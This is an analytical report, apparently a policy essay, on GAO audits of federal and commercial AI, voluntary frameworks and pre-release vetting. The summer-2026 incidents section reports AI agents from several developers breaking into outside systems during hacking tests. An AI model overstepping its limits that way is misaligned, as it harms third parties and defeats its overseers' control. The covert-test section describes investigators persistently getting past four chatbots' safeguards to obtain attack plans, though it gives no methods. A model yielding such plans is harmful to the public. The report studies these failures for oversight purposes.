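Most of these challenges are obstacles to using more AI. Only two, false or biased outputs and outputs that users cannot explain, mainly concern what the systems might do wrong. GAO had asked about challenges in using and managing the technology, so the answers do not show that officials thought harm was rare.

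All 12 agencies restricted generative AI in some way, and 11 had written specific guidelines on appropriate use. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, for example, let staff put only public information into commercial tools. GAO based these findings largely on what agencies reported and the documents they supplied. It did not test whether employees followed the rules, which would require checking what they enter into the tools, such as whether anyone pastes veterans' records into a public chatbot despite a ban. GAO made no recommendations.

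### Gaps in the guidance on privacy

The March 2026 report on privacy followed the steps of an audit more closely, though its criteria changed partway through. GAO began in July 2024, planning to assess what OMB, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation had done to meet the requirements of President Biden's executive order on AI. After President Trump revoked the order, GAO instead compared OMB's guidance with an expert panel's concerns.

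The panel met online from 13 to 15 January 2025. GAO chose 12 people, three each from federal agencies, universities, nonprofit organisations and private industry, and balanced their expertise across technology, management, and law and policy. It asked them about conflicts of interest, and none reported one that would prevent them from taking part. The industry members came from the software company Workday, a privacy firm and a law firm, so the panel included no one from a leading developer of generative AI models.

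GAO's staff used the transcripts to compile two lists. The first has ten risks, meaning harms that AI could do to privacy. These include the re-identification of people in supposedly anonymous data and "secondary use", such as training a model on health data that a hospital collected to treat patients. The second has 13 challenges, meaning difficulties in preventing such harms. GAO dropped three challenges that it could not reasonably expect OMB to solve: gaps in the law, the slowness of legislation, and the public's belief that privacy can no longer be protected. It compared the remaining ten challenges with five OMB documents, including M-25-21 and M-25-22, and two analysts reviewed the guidance to agree on each rating.

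GAO found that OMB had told agencies to update their privacy policies for AI without specifying which privacy risks to consider. In M-25-21, OMB lists factors that can create or worsen AI risks and acknowledges that the list leaves out privacy.

GAO rated two challenges as fully addressed: the shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of introducing privacy protections on a large scale. It rated the other eight, which the table summarises, as partially addressed.

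| Challenge | What OMB tells agencies | What GAO found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing models that involve sensitive data | Test before deployment | How to avoid exposing the data during the test |
| Separating sensitive data from the rest | Keep track of datasets | How to store data so that the sensitive part can be isolated |
| Lack of best practices | Put privacy terms in purchase contracts | Rules for AI that agencies build themselves |
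| Lack of metrics and incentives | Track the performance of purchased AI | Measures of the effect on privacy |
| Low public understanding of AI | Publish readable AI strategies | How to ensure people know what they are consenting to |
| Lack of protective technology | Give developers adequate computing and software | Which tools protect sensitive data |
| Lack of openness about data use | Explain in the strategy how the agency will manage privacy risk | How to cover AI in privacy impact assessments |
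| Trade-offs between performance and privacy | Test performance in real conditions | How to weigh lost performance against privacy |

A 2002 law requires agencies to conduct privacy impact assessments, in the seventh row, before they develop or buy systems that handle identifiable personal information. These assessments describe particular systems, so the public can learn much more from them than from an agency-wide strategy.

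The ratings assess only what OMB's guidance says, not how well agencies carry it out. GAO counted the skills challenge as fully addressed because OMB tells agencies to train their staff and strongly encourages them to recruit specialists, although half of the agencies in the July 2025 study had reported trouble doing that. GAO adds that the guidance should help "if effectively implemented". The "partially addressed" rating is also broad, covering everything from one useful sentence to nearly complete guidance.

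GAO made two recommendations to OMB. The first is to give examples of known privacy risks for agencies to consider when they update their policies. The second is to issue guidance on the eight missing subjects or to "facilitate additional information sharing" about them. OMB could meet the second with fairly little effort, by putting the subjects before the council of chief AI officers or the Federal Privacy Council. The first is less useful because it came late. OMB had told agencies to finish updating their policies by 29 December 2025, and GAO published on 26 March 2026, so any agency that met the deadline did so without the examples.

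GAO sent OMB its preliminary ratings and asked why OMB had not fully addressed the eight challenges. OMB gave no explanation or further documents, and it later did not comment on the draft. The audit therefore has criteria, a comparison and recommendations, but it does not establish a cause. OMB may have overlooked privacy, or it may have judged that existing law and its general privacy policy were enough and that more guidance would slow agencies down. Officials would welcome GAO's list if they had forgotten about privacy, but would probably ignore it if they had wanted shorter guidance.

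The second view has some merit, because agencies can have both too many general rules and too little advice on applying them to a new technology. Ten of the 12 agencies in the July 2025 study had complained that existing federal policy, including policy on data privacy, might not suit generative AI or could obstruct it. In 2022, GAO found that privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI. Thirteen of the 20 attributed this to missing guidance or a lack of expertise. A list of examples would help those officials without adding another approval step.

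GAO's finding that OMB's guidance has these gaps is well supported, because anyone can check the memoranda. Its claim that the gaps put people's data at risk is weaker. GAO reasons, plausibly, that agencies unaware of a risk will protect against it less well, but it gives no example of an agency that exposed personal data because of a gap in the guidance. The panel's concerns were also dated by the time GAO published them. The experts met almost three months before OMB issued the memoranda, and none of their ten risks deals specifically with agents that open files and send messages for a user.

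The largest gap the experts identified was the lack of a comprehensive U.S. privacy law, and they wanted one that explicitly covers AI. GAO had set this gap aside as beyond OMB's power. By March 2026, Congress had not acted on GAO's 2013 suggestion to consider strengthening consumer privacy law.

### What GAO learned about commercial AI

GAO has less evidence on companies because it has no general right to their records. In an October 2024 assessment, now mainly of historical interest, GAO described practices that eight developers had in common: benchmark tests, teams from several disciplines, red-teaming, monitoring after release, and policies on privacy and safety. It identified these practices from President Biden's executive order and the developers' literature, and did not evaluate whether they worked.

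GAO recorded some doubts, including an expert's comment that a developer might not use multidisciplinary teams for all of its models. Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model may then score well because it was trained on the answers. GAO also cited an expert's view that openness about training data had declined.

The April 2025 assessment covered effects on people and the environment. The trade publication MeriTalk lists the five risks to people that GAO named: unsafe systems, a lack of data privacy, cybersecurity concerns, unintentional bias and a lack of accountability. In the same assessment, GAO offered the policy option of encouraging the use of AI frameworks.

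The assessment's most important finding was that the benefits and risks of generative AI were "unknown or unclear." GAO said that estimates of its effects varied greatly because data were lacking. This was partly because companies withheld information. For example, they generally did not report details of their energy and water use, which a law could require them to disclose. But disclosure would not fill every gap, because even designers do not fully understand how their systems generate outputs, as GAO says in a passage that MeriTalk quotes. As a result, developers can often only correct a safety problem after it appears.

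GAO returned to security in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment released on 20 November. Its staff read the literature, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They concluded that AI increases the reach and speed of familiar kinds of attack. For example, in February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial generative AI services in a widespread attack and reportedly broke into several devices with stolen passwords. The devices had weak passwords and lacked a second login check, so ordinary precautions might have stopped the attack despite the attacker's use of AI.

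The assessment contains 16 policy options under four goals: four on gaps in guidance and practice, three on research, seven on managing AI tools and two on the workforce. Some are mild, such as better sharing of threat information. Others would restrict what organisations may do. One would require a person to authorise any consequential action that an AI system initiates. Another would bar autonomous AI, and AI whose outputs vary from one run to the next, from consequential cybersecurity functions until it is certified. This restriction would cover generative AI, which can produce different outputs from the same input.

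GAO also found that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating how well generative AI can attack or defend computer systems, so a certifier would have to invent a pass mark, as the two hospitals did. Some of GAO's other options, such as larger environments for testing AI, might help produce these criteria, and it would make sense to do that work before making certification compulsory.

GAO has reported much the same deficiency three times. It noted a lack of standards for evaluating models in October 2024, of measures for effects on privacy in March 2026, and of criteria in cybersecurity in November 2026. The repetition makes the finding more credible, but the sources are not fully independent, because GAO drew partly on a list of experts from an earlier generative AI project when it chose the privacy panel.

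### Why these reports give no rate of harm

Measuring how often a harm occurs requires counting both the harmful events and the occasions when one could have happened. The invented hospital had both counts, with 12 leaks in 10,000 conversations. GAO's reports give neither count for generative AI as a whole. Agency inventories list projects, and a single project might be a tool for a dozen analysts or a chatbot that answers the public all day. The attacks in the cybersecurity assessment are examples from industry reporting, and GAO does not present them as a sample.

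Expert panels cannot establish which harms are most common. When 12 people from different kinds of institution agree that AI can re-identify anonymous patients, that is good reason to think the danger is real and to guard against it, but it is not evidence that re-identification happens more often than, say, careless storage. GAO calls its list of ten risks non-exhaustive and orders it alphabetically, so an agency with the resources to address only three of them cannot tell from the list which three to choose.

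The privacy panel proposed a partial remedy: NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, would develop standard measures of AI's effects on privacy and subsidise outside auditing. With common measures, an auditor could compare one agency's chatbot with another's. But calculating a national rate of harm would also require organisations to report incidents consistently, including those that reflect badly on them.

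Audit offices in other countries face the same limits, although some have examined individual systems more closely. The UK's National Audit Office relied heavily on a survey for its March 2024 report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government*. Of the 87 public bodies that replied, 37% said they had deployed AI. The survey is useful for much the same purposes as GAO's count of projects. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using against its own audit framework and found that six did not meet all the basic requirements. None of the nine was a chatbot, and the auditors did not count how many people the failures had harmed, but they could identify which systems lacked proper controls. GAO's reviews of guidance and inventories cannot identify such systems, and its covert test of four AI platforms in 2026 was a different kind of audit.

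## What GAO's covert test of four AI platforms found

In the spring of 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get each platform to help them plan an attack in the United States. The companies did not know about the test, and GAO did not need their records, which it generally cannot demand. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked GAO to look into malicious uses of AI. GAO responded with report GAO-27-108814, dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November.

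Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, called the project something of a departure from reviewing government functions, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO also tested the products itself, whereas its 2024 assessment only recorded developers' accounts of their safeguards.

### How the test worked

GAO used survey and web-traffic data to identify the four platforms that Americans used most as of April 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios and randomly assigned two platforms to each: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators tested each platform once. GAO labelled the results A to D and did not disclose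 which company was which. It also withheld its prompts and the most dangerous parts of the answers.

According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that quotes the report at length, the investigators decided in advance to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four platforms withstood the first prompts, which came from material published by NIST, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic researchers. The investigators kept trying and eventually got past the safeguards on all four.

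This table gives the outcome as GAO reported it, without the methods of attack.

| Platform | Scenario | Safeguards triggered | Information usable for an attack | Suggested a location | Suggested a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bombing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Date and time |
| B | Bombing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Date and time |
| C | Electrical grid | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | Electrical grid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Season only |

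Each platform took less than 12 hours, under half the time allowed. Some accounts of the results are slightly inaccurate. FedScoop reports the same method for both grid plans, but GAO's table lists two different ones. GAO also writes in its summary that each platform provided details such as timing, but its table shows that Platform C did not.

The safeguards that GAO triggered included refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account only after testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. A late suspension might still help if it prompted the company to alert the police, but the user would already have read the answers.

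### How GAO checked the answers

A chatbot can produce a plan that sounds confident but would not work, so GAO checked whether these plans were workable. A bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department reviewed output for the bombing scenario, and investigators consulted a director at an association of electric companies about the grid scenario. They also did their own research and visited some of the suggested locations. They did not build a device or carry out an attack, and they could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

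According to Brinsa, GAO called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. This definition does not require the attack to succeed, which would also depend on things like the weather and the police.

The plans contained mistakes. In the Associated Press report *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Mascaro (2026) writes that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another ignored high walls that would have obscured the targets. Brinsa adds that one platform chose a venue on a day when nothing was happening there. An attacker who checked the plans, as GAO did, could have noticed all of these mistakes, but a careless one might have failed because of them. A "viable" plan was therefore not necessarily ready to use, and someone with no relevant knowledge may have been further from a working plan than the headlines suggested.

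### What the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release, and OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". GAO did not repeat the test to verify the improvements, though they may well be real.

SpaceXAI also said the output came from paid U.S. accounts, which have separate moderation policies. This limits how far the Grok result applies to other users.

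Anthropic, which makes Claude, conceded that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content out of an AI system. Mascaro reports that the company said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, according to ABC News, but Anthropic may not have received enough detail to reproduce them.

Anthropic also told GAO that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can be defeated. This is ordinary security practice, and it works best when the layers fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, one request in 1,000 gets past all three when their failures are unrelated, but one in ten does when they all miss the same requests. Brinsa suspects that the real layers have too much in common. GAO's result is compatible with that, but a persistent investigator could also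 have gotten past good layers.

In its reply, Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models. It was right to do so, because GAO tested each platform on only one of the two scenarios. If one platform had given way sooner than another, nobody could have said whether the platform or the subject explained the difference. The objection does not affect the main finding, which is about each platform separately.

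### One company's count of the prompts

One company, which Walsh did not name, gave GAO a breakdown of the more than 300 prompts GAO had submitted. FedScoop reports that a third got benign answers, a third got refusals and a third led the model to redirect the user towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said. These categories account for all the prompts, so the answers GAO was after must either be hidden by the rounding or be among those the company considered benign.

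OpenAI, which may be the company Walsh meant, gave a more exact count in its letter to GAO. It reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. OpenAI was judging its own product by its own rules, but even an accurate count would not be very reassuring, because a person planning an attack does not need most of the answers to be harmful. If each response had an independent 0.9% chance of falling short, someone who sent 100 prompts would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one that did. The assumption is crude, since users learn as they go and not every bad response is useful to an attacker, but it shows how a platform can do well on nearly every response and still fail the test.

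A developer could therefore report a refusal rate or a pass rate per response that looks excellent without disclosing how often a determined user eventually succeeds. The Generative AI Profile lets developers choose which of these figures to use.

### What four trials can establish

GAO's test is good evidence that safeguards on all four platforms could fail in the spring of 2026. One clear failure is enough to show that a safeguard does not always work. The companies did not know about the test, so they could not prepare for it or give GAO a specially protected version. GAO also tested the whole product that a customer gets, including any filters and account checks around the model, and had outsiders examine the output.

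GAO's test gives only a rough estimate of how often the safeguards fail. Each platform failed its only trial, so the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Pooling the four trials narrows the interval to between about 40% and 100%, but pooling is doubtful because the products and subjects differ. These estimates also apply only to trained investigators with up to 24 working hours. The investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI, but they knew what to try next, and GAO says the time needed could vary with the user's experience. Still, GAO succeeded in all four attempts, all in less than half the time allowed, which is unlikely to have been luck alone.

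GAO's test would not let readers rank the platforms even if GAO had named them, because its results were pass-or-fail. In a much larger exercise that NIST describes, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. They found at least one successful attack on every model they targeted, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. A pass-or-fail result would have made all of those models look equally weak.

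GAO also did not measure how much the platforms added to what people could already find. On its page about the report, GAO says the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, and saving weeks could matter a great deal. To measure the platforms' contribution, GAO would have needed a comparison group of similar people who worked on the same task with a search engine and no chatbot, and whose plans the same experts marked. The research on biological weapons that NIST cited in 2024 compared language models with a search engine. GAO's test neither confirms nor overturns that research's result, because GAO covered different weapons and newer models and had no comparison group.

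The test gives no information about later models, and the companies had replaced or updated what GAO tested by the time the report became public. New models might have better safeguards, or might give more capable help once the safeguards fail, and quite possibly both. GAO nevertheless concluded that misuse of the technology is a "growing risk". That may be true, but GAO would have to repeat the test to show an increase.

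### An earlier covert test

GAO has run covert tests before. In 2014 its investigators made up 12 people and applied for subsidised health insurance in their names, by phone and online, through the federal marketplace at HealthCare.gov. The marketplace approved 11 of them. Much like the 2026 test, this proved that the checks could fail, but GAO warned that such a small set of applications did not represent all applicants, so it could not estimate how much fraud there was.

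Unlike the AI platforms, the marketplace belongs to the government, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it. GAO could therefore examine the agency's data and procedures to see why the fictitious applicants had got through. In February 2016 GAO made eight recommendations to CMS, including a full fraud risk assessment, and the agency's parent department agreed with them. CMS completed a fraud risk assessment in 2018.

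In December 2025, GAO reported preliminary results from a new round of tests. The marketplace had approved all four of GAO's fictitious applicants for 2024, and 18 of 20 for 2025 still had subsidised coverage in September 2025. CMS had not updated its assessment since 2018. The two rounds used different applications and are too small for a precise comparison, but they give little sign that the marketplace had become much harder to deceive. GAO's investigators could still get insurance for fictitious people a decade later, even though GAO had access to the records, an agency was answerable for the problem and the department accepted GAO's advice.

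GAO had none of those advantages with the AI platforms. Its report makes no recommendations, because GAO addresses those to agencies and no agency runs ChatGPT. The report also raises no formal matter for Congress to consider, although it could have, and ends with concluding observations. In an earlier briefing on malicious use, GAO had asked policymakers what actions were needed to reduce the risk. The covert test gives them a stronger reason to answer, but little help in choosing between, say, mandatory testing before release and a duty to report dangerous users.

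### Senator Hassan's response

Hassan has taken up the report. She is due to chair the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. According to Mascaro, she told reporters that one of the committee's first hearings would cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. Several bills on advanced AI are already before Congress.

In her statement on the report, Hassan said that the threat to public safety "is no longer theoretical" and that, without action by Congress, a major AI-assisted attack was a question of when, not if. The test supports the first claim only in part, because the testers were federal employees who planned no attack. Real cases are better evidence. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, and that Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried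 and failed to build missiles with its model's help. The second claim is a forecast, and four trials cannot support it without a failure rate or a count of would-be attackers.

The hearings could produce some of the missing numbers. A Senate committee can subpoena a private company's records, including records GAO has no right to see. Hassan could ask the four companies how many users they have caught through monitoring trying to plan an attack, how many of those users got usable answers before they were caught, and how the companies' current models perform when outsiders repeat GAO's test.

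## How companies have behaved under voluntary frameworks

GAO has not checked the four AI companies' statements that they improved their products after its covert test. When an organisation says it follows a voluntary framework, outsiders similarly need some way to tell whether that is true. NIST's AI frameworks are too recent to have much of a track record, but its cybersecurity framework dates from 2014.

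### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary set of standards and procedures for protecting computer systems. NIST issued it a year after a 2013 executive order on critical infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The federal government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and financial services, and nine federal agencies led efforts to help protect them.

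GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that most of the 16 sectors had acted to encourage adoption of the framework, and that 12 had guidance on applying it. The lead agencies knew much less about whether anyone was following it. GAO revisited the question in reports with the same main title in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

| GAO report | What lead agencies knew about adoption |
|---|---|
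| February 2018 | None of the nine agencies had measured it |
| February 2020 | Two of the nine had a method for measuring it, and two more had begun to develop one |
| February 2022 | Agencies had determined adoption in three of 16 sectors and taken first steps in four |
| January 2024 | Agencies had not determined adoption of NIST's ransomware practices in any of the four sectors that GAO examined |

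Officials repeatedly told GAO that the framework's voluntary nature was one of the obstacles to getting data from companies. Companies were also free to ignore questionnaires about the framework. The Treasury Department, which leads on financial services, said it had no authority to make companies share the data.

Take-up may be good even though it has been poorly measured. All 12 organisations that GAO interviewed for the 2020 report were using the framework at least in part, and they described benefits such as spotting risks more easily. But GAO selected those 12, so their experience is weak evidence about other organisations.

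In 2018 GAO recommended that each of the nine agencies develop a way to determine adoption. By October 2025 it had closed all but Treasury's recommendation as implemented, though the quality of the evidence for those eight closures varied widely.

The Department of Defense has some of the best data because its purchasing rules require contractors to follow a NIST security standard that overlaps with the voluntary framework, and the department monitors whether contracts comply. An executive order also made the framework compulsory for federal agencies, which had to report on their use of it.

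The data are patchier where participation stayed voluntary. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered free-standing assessments to water utilities and counted 146 of 264 eligible utilities as having adopted the framework. GAO highlighted a 32% increase in those utilities' use of the recommended controls, from 38% to 50% of the controls, so the average utility still lacked half of them. The utilities had asked for the help, and EPA had no comparison group that went without it.

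GAO can close a recommendation as implemented even when nobody knows how many companies use the framework, as the Department of Agriculture's case shows. The department sent questionnaires to food and farming organisations, revised them after feedback, and concluded in January 2025 that adoption was unknown, partly because organisations were unwilling to share information. The department had done what GAO asked, so GAO closed the recommendation.

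Finding out whether the framework makes anyone safer is harder still. In 2020 GAO asked the nine agencies to report improvements that resulted from using the framework, and by mid-2026 it was still waiting for Energy and Treasury. One of the better results is a decline in known, exploited vulnerabilities on the networks of organisations enrolled in a federal scanning service between April 2022 and June 2023. This at least measures weaknesses in real systems instead of paperwork, but the organisations had volunteered for scanning, and the scanning itself may have prompted them to fix the flaws.

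The Department of Transportation has resisted one of GAO's 2024 recommendations, which was to determine how far its sector follows practices against ransomware. It argues that the result would be a snapshot, based on voluntary answers that it could neither verify nor treat as comprehensive. That describes the data fairly. GAO replies that even a snapshot would provide a baseline, which seems right as long as nobody treats it as an audit.

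### The 2023 commitments to the White House

The AI companies' promises to the White House are easier to study because there were only 16 signatories, so researchers could examine each one. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments from 2023 into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met, and zero for the rest.

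Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. One commitment, for example, includes "protecting children" without specifying what a company must do.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

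Even the average somewhat overstates how well the companies did. They scored 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and the researchers still gave those companies the points. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the average falls to about 47%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they record Palantir as having both no points and full marks. Either figure is the lowest average of the eight commitments.

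These scores measure public disclosure, which can understate or overstate what companies do in practice. A company might guard its model weights well but not disclose how, because the details could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so companies could stay silent on the other seven without breaking a promise. A company could also earn a point by describing a policy that its staff neglect. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

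Commercial incentives probably explain some of the pattern. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming that covered every risk area in the commitments.

The study cannot show whether signing changed companies' behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but they may already have been doing more safety work. To find out, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed, or compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such commitments, companies publish a report on what they did for each one, a step the White House did not ask for in 2023.

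### Who uses the AI RMF?

There is even less evidence on the AI RMF. Recent surveys cover AI policies and risk frameworks in general, so they give only an upper limit on how common its use is.

Gallagher, an insurance broker, surveyed more than 1,200 businesses worldwide and found that 43% had not implemented any formal framework for managing AI risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026). The other 57% may not all use the AI RMF, since a business might follow the ISO standard or its own framework instead.

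ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, describes its 2026 poll in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*. BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey* says 38% of respondents reported a formal AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, while 25% reported no active policy. The respondents were individuals whose jobs involve managing technology risk, and employers with such staff are probably more likely than most to have a policy. ISACA sells AI training and credentials, and Gallagher sells cover for business risks, so both have some commercial interest in publicising gaps.

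Organisations can choose which parts of the AI RMF to follow, so even a "yes" to a survey question that named the framework would reveal little. It would be more useful to ask organisations whether they have written down a risk tolerance and whether they have ever delayed a launch because a system exceeded it, since both answers can be checked.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on large language models. It found that scholars had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects, and that the field had no shared metrics for accountability.

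### Vetting models before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that assesses their hacking abilities.

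Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public release.

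The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, so a company that declines to take part breaks no rule. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether the government might still use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. The Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that the process is too weak. It points out that the administration cut the access period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, and blames pressure from industry.

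Several companies have agreed to reviews of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the AI Safety Institute by the end of 2024. In May 2026, a month before the order, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews by the same body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI said in June that it would comply with the order, as Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models and the White House was urging Meta to join them, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

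Less is on record about what happened once the framework was ready. Officials went over it with companies on 4 August but announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

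Some of the framework's contents have leaked. It covers closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service, but not open models, which anyone can download. It applies to "state-of-the-art" models that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term, according to people who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). A developer could therefore decide in good faith that its model falls outside the framework, and outsiders would have no text they could use to challenge that decision.

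There is a reasonable argument for keeping the hacking tests secret, because publishing them could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass. But the government could still publish the names of participating companies, the number of models it has reviewed and the number of releases that developers delayed as a result, without revealing the tests. Without this information, the public can see that companies agreed to be reviewed but not whether the reviews made any difference.

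### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during tests. In early August, Nolan (2026) reported that Meta had also disclosed a breach of another company during safety testing, making it the third major developer to do so.

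OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the study of the 2023 commitments. Both had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, and these incidents happened during that testing. But none of the study's 30 indicators covers keeping a model under test out of other people's computers. The closest promise is a general one to manage AI risks proactively. A company could therefore have kept every specific promise it made in 2023 and still have let its model into someone else's system.

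The commitments were almost as vague about disclosure. Companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, but they set no deadline for reporting an incident and did not promise to tell the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless disclosed a good deal. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of the OpenAI incident in August. Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September. It traced its four cases to a misconfiguration that had connected the tests to the internet. It also judged its models' behaviour misaligned, meaning they had acted in ways the company did not want. This is more candour than the 2023 commitments required, and it counts in the companies' favour.

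It is hard to know how complete the public count of incidents is, because it includes only those that companies notice and choose to disclose. A developer that monitors its tests carefully may therefore look worse than one that does not. The disclosures had no consequences under the commitments, which gave nobody the power to investigate or impose a penalty. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on state law rather than the commitments.

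### Testing the case for voluntary frameworks

Supporters of voluntary frameworks argue that they are quick to produce, draw on companies' expertise and give everyone a common vocabulary. They also say that customers and insurers can persuade companies to follow the frameworks without a new law. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different approaches and focus on something other than minimising their legal risk.

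Voluntary frameworks can be produced quickly. NIST took about a year to write the Cybersecurity Framework, and in 2026 officials finished the framework for vetting models within their 60-day deadline. Companies can act fast too. Six of them signed the White House accord less than three weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Finding out whether anyone follows a framework has taken much longer. Eight years after NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework, agencies could describe its adoption in only three sectors.

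Developers know things about their models that officials do not, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all commented on a draft of the vetting framework. Their advice probably made it more workable. But these companies also have an interest in light requirements, and outsiders cannot judge how far that interest shaped a text they are not allowed to read. NIST's public comment process for the Generative AI Profile made industry influence easier to judge. A regulator can also consult experts before writing a binding rule, so expertise is a stronger argument for consultation than for keeping the framework voluntary.

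The best-supported benefit of voluntary frameworks is a shared vocabulary. EPA measured water utilities against the five functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. The Department of Health and Human Services did the same for hospitals and found that those that answered its survey had adopted about 71% of the framework. Both assessments would have been harder if every organisation had described its security in its own terms. The 2023 commitments had no such structure, so researchers had to write their own criteria before scoring them.

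Voluntary frameworks may also spare companies from conflicting rules. In July 2026 GAO warned that a cybersecurity reporting requirement for publicly traded companies might duplicate or conflict with rules for particular sectors, and that federal efforts to streamline such rules had made limited progress. This is a drawback of regulation, but it comes from several regulators writing overlapping rules, and Congress could reduce it by putting one of them in charge.

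**Contracts** have a good record, at least in defence. Among companies that underwent the Department of Defense's cybersecurity review more than once, use of the recommended practices improved by an average of 42%. As with the water utilities, the companies that returned may have been the keenest to improve. The department's monitoring of contracts also excludes commercial off-the-shelf products, which could well include an ordinary chatbot subscription. And a contract makes the framework an obligation for the seller, so its success supports binding frameworks as much as voluntary ones.

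The claim about insurers is plausible but largely untested for AI. An insurer could charge less to a hospital that follows the AI RMF, or refuse to cover one that has never tested its chatbot. To set the discount, it would need to know how often harm occurs at organisations that follow the framework and at those that do not, and nobody has that data yet.

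## Outside auditors hired by AI companies

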